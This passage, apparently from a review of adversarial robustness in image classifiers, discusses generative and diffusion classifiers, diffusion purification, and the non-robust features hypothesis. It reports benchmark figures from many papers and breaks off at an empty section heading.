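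Fetaya and colleagues used a flow, an invertible network that gives the exact density of any image under the model. When they trained it on likelihood alone, it classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving the label extra weight raised this to 84.0% but slightly lowered the likelihood.

One explanation for the low accuracy is that the label contributes very little to the likelihood. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to shortens its description by at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, while the model needs about 3.5 bits for each of the image's 3,072 values, or more than 10,000 bits in total. A model can therefore assign high likelihood to photographs while capturing almost no information about their classes.

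To see whether the model kept the classes apart, they blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the model assigned the blends much lower likelihoods than real digits, and every blend passed a likelihood threshold for real images in only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend of every pair passed, although 21% of real test images failed.

The contrast was similar when attacks also had to pass the threshold. One attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image within an L2 distance of 0.13 but on no MNIST digit within 1.5, though a different attack succeeded on about 15% of the digits.

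A further experiment suggests that the cause is variation unrelated to the class. Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still easy to classify, and the model reached 98% accuracy, but it again assigned blends of two images as high a likelihood as real ones.

Likelihood can also be misleading about entire datasets. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. It needed 3.46 bits per value for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers, so it assigned the house numbers a much higher likelihood. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

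A point can have high density without being typical of a distribution. For example, the densest point of a high-dimensional normal distribution is its centre, but samples almost never fall near it. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for a simplified flow, the means and variances of the two datasets can explain the higher likelihood of the house numbers. A density model may therefore describe its training images well but fail to identify the set of images that people would accept, which the third sense of learning the manifold requires it to do.

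### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, train a network to predict the random noise that has been added to photographs at many strengths. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The predictions also give an estimate of the score, the direction in which an image's log-density rises fastest.

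A diffusion classifier uses a network that takes a class as an additional input. It adds noise to the image at many levels, predicts the noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, write this as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}\,[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|^2\,]\big)}{\sum_c \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}\,[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2\,]\big)} ,$$

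where ε is now the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction, $x_t$ the image at noise level $t$, and $w_t$ a weight. The average error approximates the log-likelihood of the image under each class.

They compared this classifier with earlier generative ones on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. One of the earlier classifiers, from *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann and Schott, 2021), was built from a closely related type of model. It had competitive likelihoods and high accuracy, but its developers had already found it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The table also includes "warping", an attack that shifts parts of the image slightly.

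| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and Schott | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Diffusion classifier after adjusting the image | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Adversarially trained network (L-infinity) | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |

The plain diffusion classifier was trained without adversarial examples, so its result of 35.94% gives the prediction some support. Its resistance to warping is more striking, because adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations gave almost no protection from warping.

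The method in the third row adds a step before classification that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make the image more likely. The same step gave 71.68% with an ordinary classifier, so most of the improvement comes from this step. The evaluation used approximate gradients for it. Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients only for a shortened version, where robust accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with approximate ones.

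Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, modified the method to classify noisy images. Their proof guarantees correct labels for more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images against any attack within an L2 budget of 0.5.

### Moving images back towards the manifold

Purification uses the generative model only to clean the input and leaves the decision to an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adds moderate noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the denoising should return the image to the manifold. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the object.

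Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 40.93% to 44.39% on ImageNet at 4/255, depending on the classifier. Later evaluations that computed gradients more completely found much lower accuracy on CIFAR-10: 46.84% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024), and 44.53% in Chen and colleagues' evaluation.

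Even these figures depend much on randomness. The defence adds different noise each time, so an attacker has to prepare a perturbation without knowing what the noise will be. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) used the same noise for the attack and the test, and robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also concludes that the defence relies mainly on randomness, and in a similar test robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.8%. Nie and colleagues' own results hinted at this, since a version with less randomness reached only 39.86%.

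A real attacker cannot fix the noise, so randomness offers some protection. But it would hinder an attacker regardless of what the diffusion model had learned, so the fixed-noise figures are better evidence about the model itself.

Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification does not restore the original image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification. With the noise fixed, however, purification brought nearby images closer together, shrinking a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 to 0.24. The more the neighbourhood shrank, the higher the robust accuracy was. They report that purification mainly compresses off-manifold changes and largely preserves on-manifold ones. This is off-manifold robustness, the second sense of learning the manifold, and the diffusion model acquired it without adversarial training.

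Even after this compression, perturbations can still be large enough to fool an ordinary classifier. The longest perturbation within 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, and a quarter of that is still more than the roughly 0.30 that fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Shamir and colleagues. Chen and colleagues observed that perturbations did not make the purifier produce an object of another class, but some of the perturbation survived and misled the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purification usually smooths perturbations into consistent directions instead of reversing them.

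Recent methods do better. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the image gradually, using a diffusion model's predictions at several noise levels. It reached 88.27% on CIFAR-10 in an evaluation with approximate gradients and 71.09% in a fuller one on 128 images. A variant reached 87.50% in the fuller evaluation, above the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's collection. That variant also uses a model of typical perturbations, trained on adversarial examples, so its result does not come from knowledge of natural images alone.

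Wesego and Rooshenas also tested smooth, coarse perturbations with no norm limit. These reduced the accuracy of standard diffusion purification to 0%, while the variant kept 90.10% on a sample of 64 images. Nguyen and Ta (2026) used stronger noise in *NADD* and reached 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, which they report as a record.

### Training on generated images

Generative models can also supply training data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added diffusion-generated images to adversarial training. Their networks reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.58 points above the previous best. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they reached 42.67%, a gain of 8.03 points. They also beat earlier networks trained with additional real photographs.

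Generated images seem to help because adversarial training needs a great deal of data, and they give its search for adversarial perturbations more starting points. They could instead help by passing on what the generator has learned about the image distribution, but this seems less likely, because Stutz and colleagues found that more data from the manifold did little for pixel robustness without adversarial training.

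*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), however, found that predicting robustness across 238 training runs required the quality of the synthetic images as well as their number. It also estimates that reaching human robustness by scaling current methods would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer. The two readings overlap here, since a better generator produces images that are more useful as data.

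Methods that use a diffusion model's internal representations are a more direct test. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on these representations without full adversarial training. The classifiers were meaningfully robust, but less so than the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that aligning a classifier's representations with those of a diffusion model improved adversarial training. Extra images cannot explain that gain, so the diffusion model itself seems to contribute some useful information.

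### Good generators and fragile classifiers

Zimmermann and Schott's classifier had good likelihoods and 95% accuracy, but no robustness. Modelling the distribution well by the usual measures is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. One could still defend the original prediction by arguing that the model was only an approximation and that an exact one would be robust.

Chen and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They derived a formula for the diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on a given set of images, and the classifier built from it had 100% robust accuracy. But the set included the test images with their correct labels. The classifier favours the class whose stored images are closest, so it only had to match each perturbed image to its own original. The result shows that images of different classes are far apart compared with the perturbation budget, but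 it doesn't show that a model could learn to classify new photographs robustly.

There is better evidence that robustness is possible in principle. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) treated the output of generative models as the true image distribution and calculated limits on robustness under L2 perturbations. Existing robust classifiers fell far short of these limits, so the distribution alone does not seem to explain how fragile they are.

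Approximation error could well explain the fragility, because very little error is needed. At a class probability of 99.999%, the correct class's log-likelihood exceeds the next highest by only about 17 bits, while the flow of Fetaya and colleagues used more than 10,000 bits to describe an image. An error of 0.2% in one class's log-likelihood could therefore change the label.

Fetaya and colleagues also constructed a case in which a nearly perfect model fails on almost half of the data. Nearly all of the first class lies in a thin shell around a ball, and a tiny fraction lies inside the ball. An even smaller fraction of the second class lies inside the ball, and the rest is far away. The model is exact for the second class but spreads the first evenly over the ball and shell together. In high dimensions, almost all of that combined volume is in the shell, so the model wrongly assigns the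 inside of the ball to the second class.

Suppose the space has 3,072 dimensions, the ball has radius 1, the shell is 0.1 thick, and the fractions inside the ball are one in a million and one in a billion. The model then differs from the true distribution by less than 0.001 bits on average. Yet an attacker can move almost any point of the first class into the ball with a step of at most 0.1, and the model assigns the result a higher likelihood than the original.

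Approximation error can therefore be used to defend the prediction, but the model would then need to be far more accurate than likelihoods or convincing samples can show. It would have to get the ratio of class densities right even where data are extremely rare. If the data lie exactly on a manifold, every class has zero density off it, so there is no correct ratio to learn there. Training with noise gives each class some density everywhere, which may be one reason diffusion classifiers resist attacks better than flows.

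Noise training alone does not guarantee robustness, since Zimmermann and Schott's model used it too. They computed the likelihood of the image, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged prediction errors over many noise levels. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed, but it suggests that robustness also depends on how a classifier turns a model of images into a label.

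## Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks are fragile because they learn faint patterns that predict what a photograph shows but that an attacker can change without people noticing. This is almost the opposite of the explanation that classifiers are fragile because they model the image distribution badly. To test their proposal, they trained networks on images that look mislabelled to people and found that the networks could then classify ordinary photographs.

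### Useful features and robust features

They state their formal definitions for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and shift and scale every feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \geq \rho ,$$

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays correlated with the label under the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

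$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make it point to the wrong class on average.

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

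$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big] .$$

A feature affects this loss only through its usefulness, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, so ordinary training gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, even one that a perturbation could reverse. Adversarial training penalises reliance on such non-robust features. In experiments on synthetic data with known features, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

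The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. In the toy world of grey pictures, it covers classifier B's score, even though all of the score's useful information comes from the first value and the attacker exploits only the other values, which are useless. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation.

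### A visible feature and a faint one

Suppose an image consists of two independent, normally distributed values, one visible and one faint. The visible value has a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint value has means of 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its positive-class mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/1² = 1 for the visible value and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for the faint one.

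An average positive image scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the faint value by 0.2, the score becomes 1 + 40 × (−0.1) = −3 and the label flips, although the visible value has not changed.

After scaling, the visible feature has a usefulness of 0.71 and the faint one 0.89. Under the worst perturbation of length 0.2, these become 0.57 and −0.89. The faint feature is more useful but non-robust, so training a network only for accuracy favours relying on it.

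Ilyas and colleagues prove several theorems about data of this kind in any number of dimensions $d$, with class means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring a change $\delta$. The attacker can only make changes up to a certain ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2$, while the classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, which counts standard deviations. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the visible value but four standard deviations in the faint one.

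Their first theorem concerns an attacker who pays a penalty, at a rate $C$, for longer perturbations. The attacker tries to make each image as improbable as possible for its class, and the extra loss this causes is proportional to

$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d .$$

With $C = 800$, the expression is about 3.0 in the two-feature example, and nearly all of it comes from the faint feature. If the two features had equal variances with the same total, the expression would be about 0.01. By the theorem, an equal division of the variance always gives the smallest loss, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor.

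The second theorem describes what training against perturbations does. The learned means stay the same, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2} ,$$

where λ falls as the perturbation budget grows. For perturbations with a typical length of 0.2, λ is about 21 in the example. The learned variance of the faint feature rises from 0.0025 to 0.060, while that of the visible feature rises only from 1 to 1.09. The classifier therefore treats the faint feature as much noisier than it is and gives it far less weight.

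| Classifier | Weights (visible, faint) | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1, 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Trained against perturbations | 0.91, 1.67 | 88.1% | 77.7% |
| Visible feature only | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |

A robust classifier is less accurate here because the faint feature contains information that the visible one lacks. Ilyas and colleagues also give an example without this trade-off, in which one boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one. They prove that robust training can bring the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the class means.

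The most accurate classifier in the table uses the exact distribution, so approximation error can't explain its fragility. One could object, as Stutz and colleagues did to a similar toy dataset, that this classifier makes no mistake. An image with values 1 and −0.1 is about 400 times as likely to come from the negative class as from the positive one, so its score of −3 has the correct sign. The example resembles photographs only if people decide the correct label and ignore the faint feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon" because people choose which changes should not matter.

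Results for normal distributions may also fail to carry over to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier for such data can reach perfect accuracy even when the training perturbations are so strong that almost all of the data are effectively mislabelled. Nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10, so experiments are needed to determine whether photographs contain useful, non-robust features.

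### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features cause the fragility, a training set without them should produce a robust network even with ordinary training. Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Its last hidden layer turns an image $x$ into a list of activations, $g(x)$. The network's output is a linear function of these activations, so they can stand for the features it uses.

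For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$ with label $y$, they picked another training image at random, regardless of its class. They then changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's activations were close to those for $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2 .$$

The resulting image, $x_r$, went into the new training set with the label $y$. Because the starting image was random, anything the procedure left unchanged had no relation to the label. The method assumes that matching the robust network's features does not also copy other features of $x$ into $x_r$.

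They trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a second training set by the same procedure but matched the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | L2, 0.25 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
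| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robustified images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, and attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered that accuracy by at most two percentage points. The control shows that the matching procedure alone does not create robustness. Networks with a different architecture from the original gave the same results, so the images did not just encode one network's weights.

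The control images also tend to resemble the random image they started from, so many of them look mislabelled. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When the procedure started from noise instead of photographs, this figure fell to 45.60%, while a network trained on the robustified version reached 84.10%.

The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap seems to arise because robustified images differ from photographs. In one version, accuracy under the weaker attack was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

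The experiment shows that the training data affect how robust a network becomes, since the architecture and the training method stayed the same. The method still depends on adversarial training, because the filtering used an adversarially trained network. The robustified images may carry over much of what that network had learned.

### Relabelling adversarial examples

The next experiment asked whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues built the training set as follows:

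1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Perturb the image slightly, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label.

A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network from scratch on such images alone, then tested it on unmodified test images with their original labels.

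In one version, they chose the target at random from all the classes, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten kept its own label. In the other, the target was always the class after the image's own in the list. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
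|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10%. The baseline for ImageNet is harder to set because the nine groups are uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so if the test images are equally uneven, a classifier that always answered "dog" would get about 58% right. But the relabelled images would not teach a network to do this, because with fixed targets all the dogs are labelled "cat".

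The networks also scored 55% and 44% on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, so it is unlikely that they had merely exploited quirks of the old one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained on the random version scored well above chance on five sets of medical images.

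### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, a small perturbation can make even a robust feature slightly informative. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Random labels are uncorrelated with this feature, but if the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards each target, images labelled "cat" average 0.1 and images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network could learn the robust feature from this slight difference and use it to classify real cats and dogs correctly.

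A network can't do well this way when the targets are fixed. If all cats get the label "dog" and all dogs get the label "cat", the feature averages 0.9 for images labelled "dog" and −0.9 for images labelled "cat", so a network that relies on it will get real cats and dogs wrong. To do well on the test set, the network has to learn something from the perturbations that outweighs the visible features, even though the visible features predict the training labels very well.

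Ilyas and colleagues measured this competition by scoring the fixed-target network twice. It gave test images their original label 43.7% of the time and the next label in the list, which the visible features would suggest, 16.2% of the time. When an adversarially trained network made the perturbations instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Its perturbations apparently contained few strongly predictive non-robust features, so the new network learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. With random targets, perturbations from the adversarially trained network still produced 25.2% accuracy, well above chance, which is consistent with the concern that robust features leak in.

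The fixed-target test also rules out the kind of fragility that classifier B has. An attack that used B to perturb and relabel the grey pictures would brighten the irrelevant values in "dark" pictures, dim them in "bright" ones, and swap the labels. A new classifier trained on the results could learn from the irrelevant values, but these are all 0.5 on unmodified pictures, so they wouldn't help it classify those. Or it could learn from the first value, which the swapped labels would link to the wrong class. Either way, it would do no better than chance on unmodified pictures.

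If the attacks on CIFAR-10 networks had exploited only leftover starting weights, as in the theory of Melamed and colleagues, the new networks should have failed in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar argument against Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples come from overfitting, because quirks of the training sample would not help a new network classify new photographs.

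### What the perturbations contain

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how class information could get into a perturbation. They studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on images $x_n$ that are nearly orthogonal to each other. After long training, such a network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$, where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights. The perturbation that moves an image furthest towards a target label $t$ within an L2 budget of ε is then

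$$\eta = \epsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|} .$$

The perturbation is thus a faint blend of all the training images, with those of the target class added and the others subtracted. A second network trained on the perturbed images learns a boundary with two terms, one from the mislabelled images themselves and one equal to the original network's boundary scaled in proportion to the perturbation size ε. When the targets are random, the images' contributions mostly cancel, while the perturbations' contributions add up. For a test image weakly correlated with all $N$ training images, the first term is at most of order $d/N$ and the second is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$, so with enough data the two networks classify the image the same way.

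The theorem explains how the experiment can work, but it does not apply directly to CIFAR-10. Its orthogonality condition can hold for at most 3,072 images the size of CIFAR-10's, and the training set has 50,000. Kumano and colleagues also did not consider whether the information in the perturbations is non-robust.

The relabelling experiments weaken the usual inference from adversarial examples about on-manifold accuracy. The new networks learned from the perturbations and then classified unmodified photographs well, so photographs of different classes must differ along some of the same directions. Ordinary networks are accurate on the manifold partly because they are sensitive to those directions, but this sensitivity can also cause errors there. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones.

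The experiments also make it harder to divide changes into on-manifold and off-manifold. If photographs vary only slightly along a useful direction, as with the faint feature, an estimated manifold may leave that direction out. A measure of off-manifold robustness based on that estimate would then count the network's use of the feature as a fault. As for the perceptual manifold, the network and people still disagree about the perturbed dog, but at least part of the disagreement comes from a real regularity in photographs that people do not use.

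### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples built against one network often fool another. On the features account, this happens because two networks trained on similar data are likely to find the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of these patterns will mislead both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images to see how well it could learn the ResNet's non-robust features. They also measured how often adversarial examples made with the ResNet fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. In this small sample, the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. The same pattern appeared when they counted only cases in which the ordinary network gave the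 attacker's chosen label.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tested an extreme case, using adversarial examples designed not to transfer. New networks trained on these examples could not learn to classify. Engstrom and colleagues report that this result falls on the same trend line as the five architectures.

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) took images that two networks both classified correctly and perturbed them to fool the first. When the second network was also fooled, it usually chose the same wrong class. The correlation between how often a network was fooled and how often it made the same mistake was above 0.99. The shared mistakes are further evidence that a perturbation does more than push an image into a region where networks behave erratically, because erratic behaviour would give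 little reason to expect the networks to agree.

In one test, even two networks with the same architecture and starting weights assigned different wrong classes to about 20% of the adversarial examples. Waseda and colleagues suggest that this happens because a perturbation can contain features of several classes. If a perturbed cat image has both dog and frog features, a network will label it according to which features it relies on more. The researchers present evidence that such images do contain non-robust features of both classes. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, since both matching and differing mistakes now fit it.

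Adversarial examples that fool one model may not fool another, even if both are vulnerable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, which makes sense if the two kinds of model learn different features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also finds poor transfer between networks trained with different kinds of objective. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) finds that universal perturbations, each of which works on many images, transfer much less well than ordinary ones, and infers that networks share fewer of the features that universal perturbations exploit.

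However, the most widely shared features do not seem to be the most fragile. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples transfer better when the network used to make them is slightly robust, and that the gain is large for attacks that aim at a particular class. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from adversarially trained networks transfer well, and suggests that they disrupt meaningful parts of the object that many networks rely on. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found stronger transfer among adversarially trained networks than among ordinary ones or between the two groups.

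These findings are compatible with the definitions, because a feature is robust only relative to a budget. The faint feature in the example survives a perturbation of 0.05 but not one of 0.2. A slightly robust network could have discarded the most fragile features and kept others that a larger perturbation can still reverse. But the findings suggest that shared features explain transfer better than non-robust features in particular. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, in which transfer depends on whether two networks arrange their features similarly.

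### Explanations and other causes

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation of an ordinary network's decision cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. If the network classifies an image as a cat partly because of a pattern that looks like static, a faithful explanation has to include the static. Some methods produce cleaner explanations by favouring smooth or recognisable patterns, but on this view they hide features that the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues propose changing the training to build in human assumptions about which features should count, which adversarial training already does to some extent.

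This may also explain why robust networks need more data. Adversarial training discards some of the predictive information in each image, so the network has to learn the remaining features from more examples.

Ilyas and colleagues allow that some adversarial examples work without changing useful features, and they cite Nakkiran's non-transferable examples as one case. Engstrom and colleagues repeat the point and add that overfitting and high dimension could also produce adversarial examples that are simply bugs. They argue that fixing such bugs would not make a network robust as long as it still relied on useful, non-robust features. They also do not attribute the problem to the dataset alone, since some architectures might be unable to learn these features even when the data contain them.

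## Later tests of whether non-robust features are real

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with replies by Engstrom and colleagues. Three of the comments tested the relabelling experiment, in which a network trained only on perturbed images with the attacker's labels learned to classify ordinary photographs. The replies described two possible worlds. In one, networks are sensitive to directions that are useless for classifying real images, and better training might fix this. In the other, those directions are useful, so accurate networks will tend to rely on them.

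### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran argued that both worlds are real, and built adversarial examples that belong to the first. An ordinary targeted attack lowers a network's loss for the wrong class. Nakkiran's attack also tries to keep ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, correct on the same image. If $f$ is the attacked network, $f_i$ the others, $y$ the true class and $t$ the target, the attack minimises

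$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big] .$$

Nakkiran measured how often these examples fooled a freshly trained network into choosing the target class, then repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with them. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for L-infinity and 2.5 for L2. The last two columns give the share of ordinary test images that the retrained network assigned to their true class and to the next class in the list, which is the class a network would choose if it had learned from the visible features.

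| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

New networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned to rely on the visible features, and so gave the wrong answer. The attack's second term pushes the image towards its true class, so the perturbation may add evidence for that class, which would make the fixed-target test harder to pass. To remove this possible confound, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, where evidence for the true class does not help predict the label. Accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations, so the non-transferring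 ones contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

The rows for ordinary attacks also qualify the original result. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbations scored higher than the visible features, 43.7% to 16.2%. In these rows, they scored only slightly higher under L2 attacks and lower under L-infinity attacks. Ordinary perturbations seem to carry class information, but whether a network relies more on it than on the visible features depends on the attack and the training.

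Nakkiran also designed a dataset on which networks become vulnerable to small perturbations although the task has no non-robust features. Every image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have wrong labels. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image, although the network had still been robust after one pass through the data.

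A change of 0.01 leaves about 95% of the pixel values within the range the noise already covers. These adversarial examples are therefore almost ordinary members of the dataset, and they count as on-manifold errors, like the errors on the spheres. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and noted that networks stay robust on the black and white images if there is no label noise or overfitting.

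Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Classifier B's score is such a feature, since it equals classifier A's on every grey picture. Goh (2019) raised a related problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A feature can mix a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. The fixed-target test guards against this problem.

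### Robust information in the relabelled images

With random targets, a perturbation can also contain traces of robust features. Goh (2019) measured this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage* using the ten features of a robust linear classifier. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its robustness to L2 perturbations of length 0.25 can be calculated exactly. Goh then trained a linear classifier using only these ten features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on the random-target images, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target images.

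Goh compares the 23.5% accuracy from leaked robust features with a total of 88%, but the 88% matches the result of Ilyas and colleagues on Restricted ImageNet. Their random-target network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so robust features could account for more than a third of its accuracy, or about a quarter of its gain over guessing. The 23.5% is a lower bound because a deeper network might extract more from the leaked features. Goh found no leakage with fixed targets and concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in that version. Engstrom and colleagues replied that concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for including it.

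### Learning from another network's mistakes

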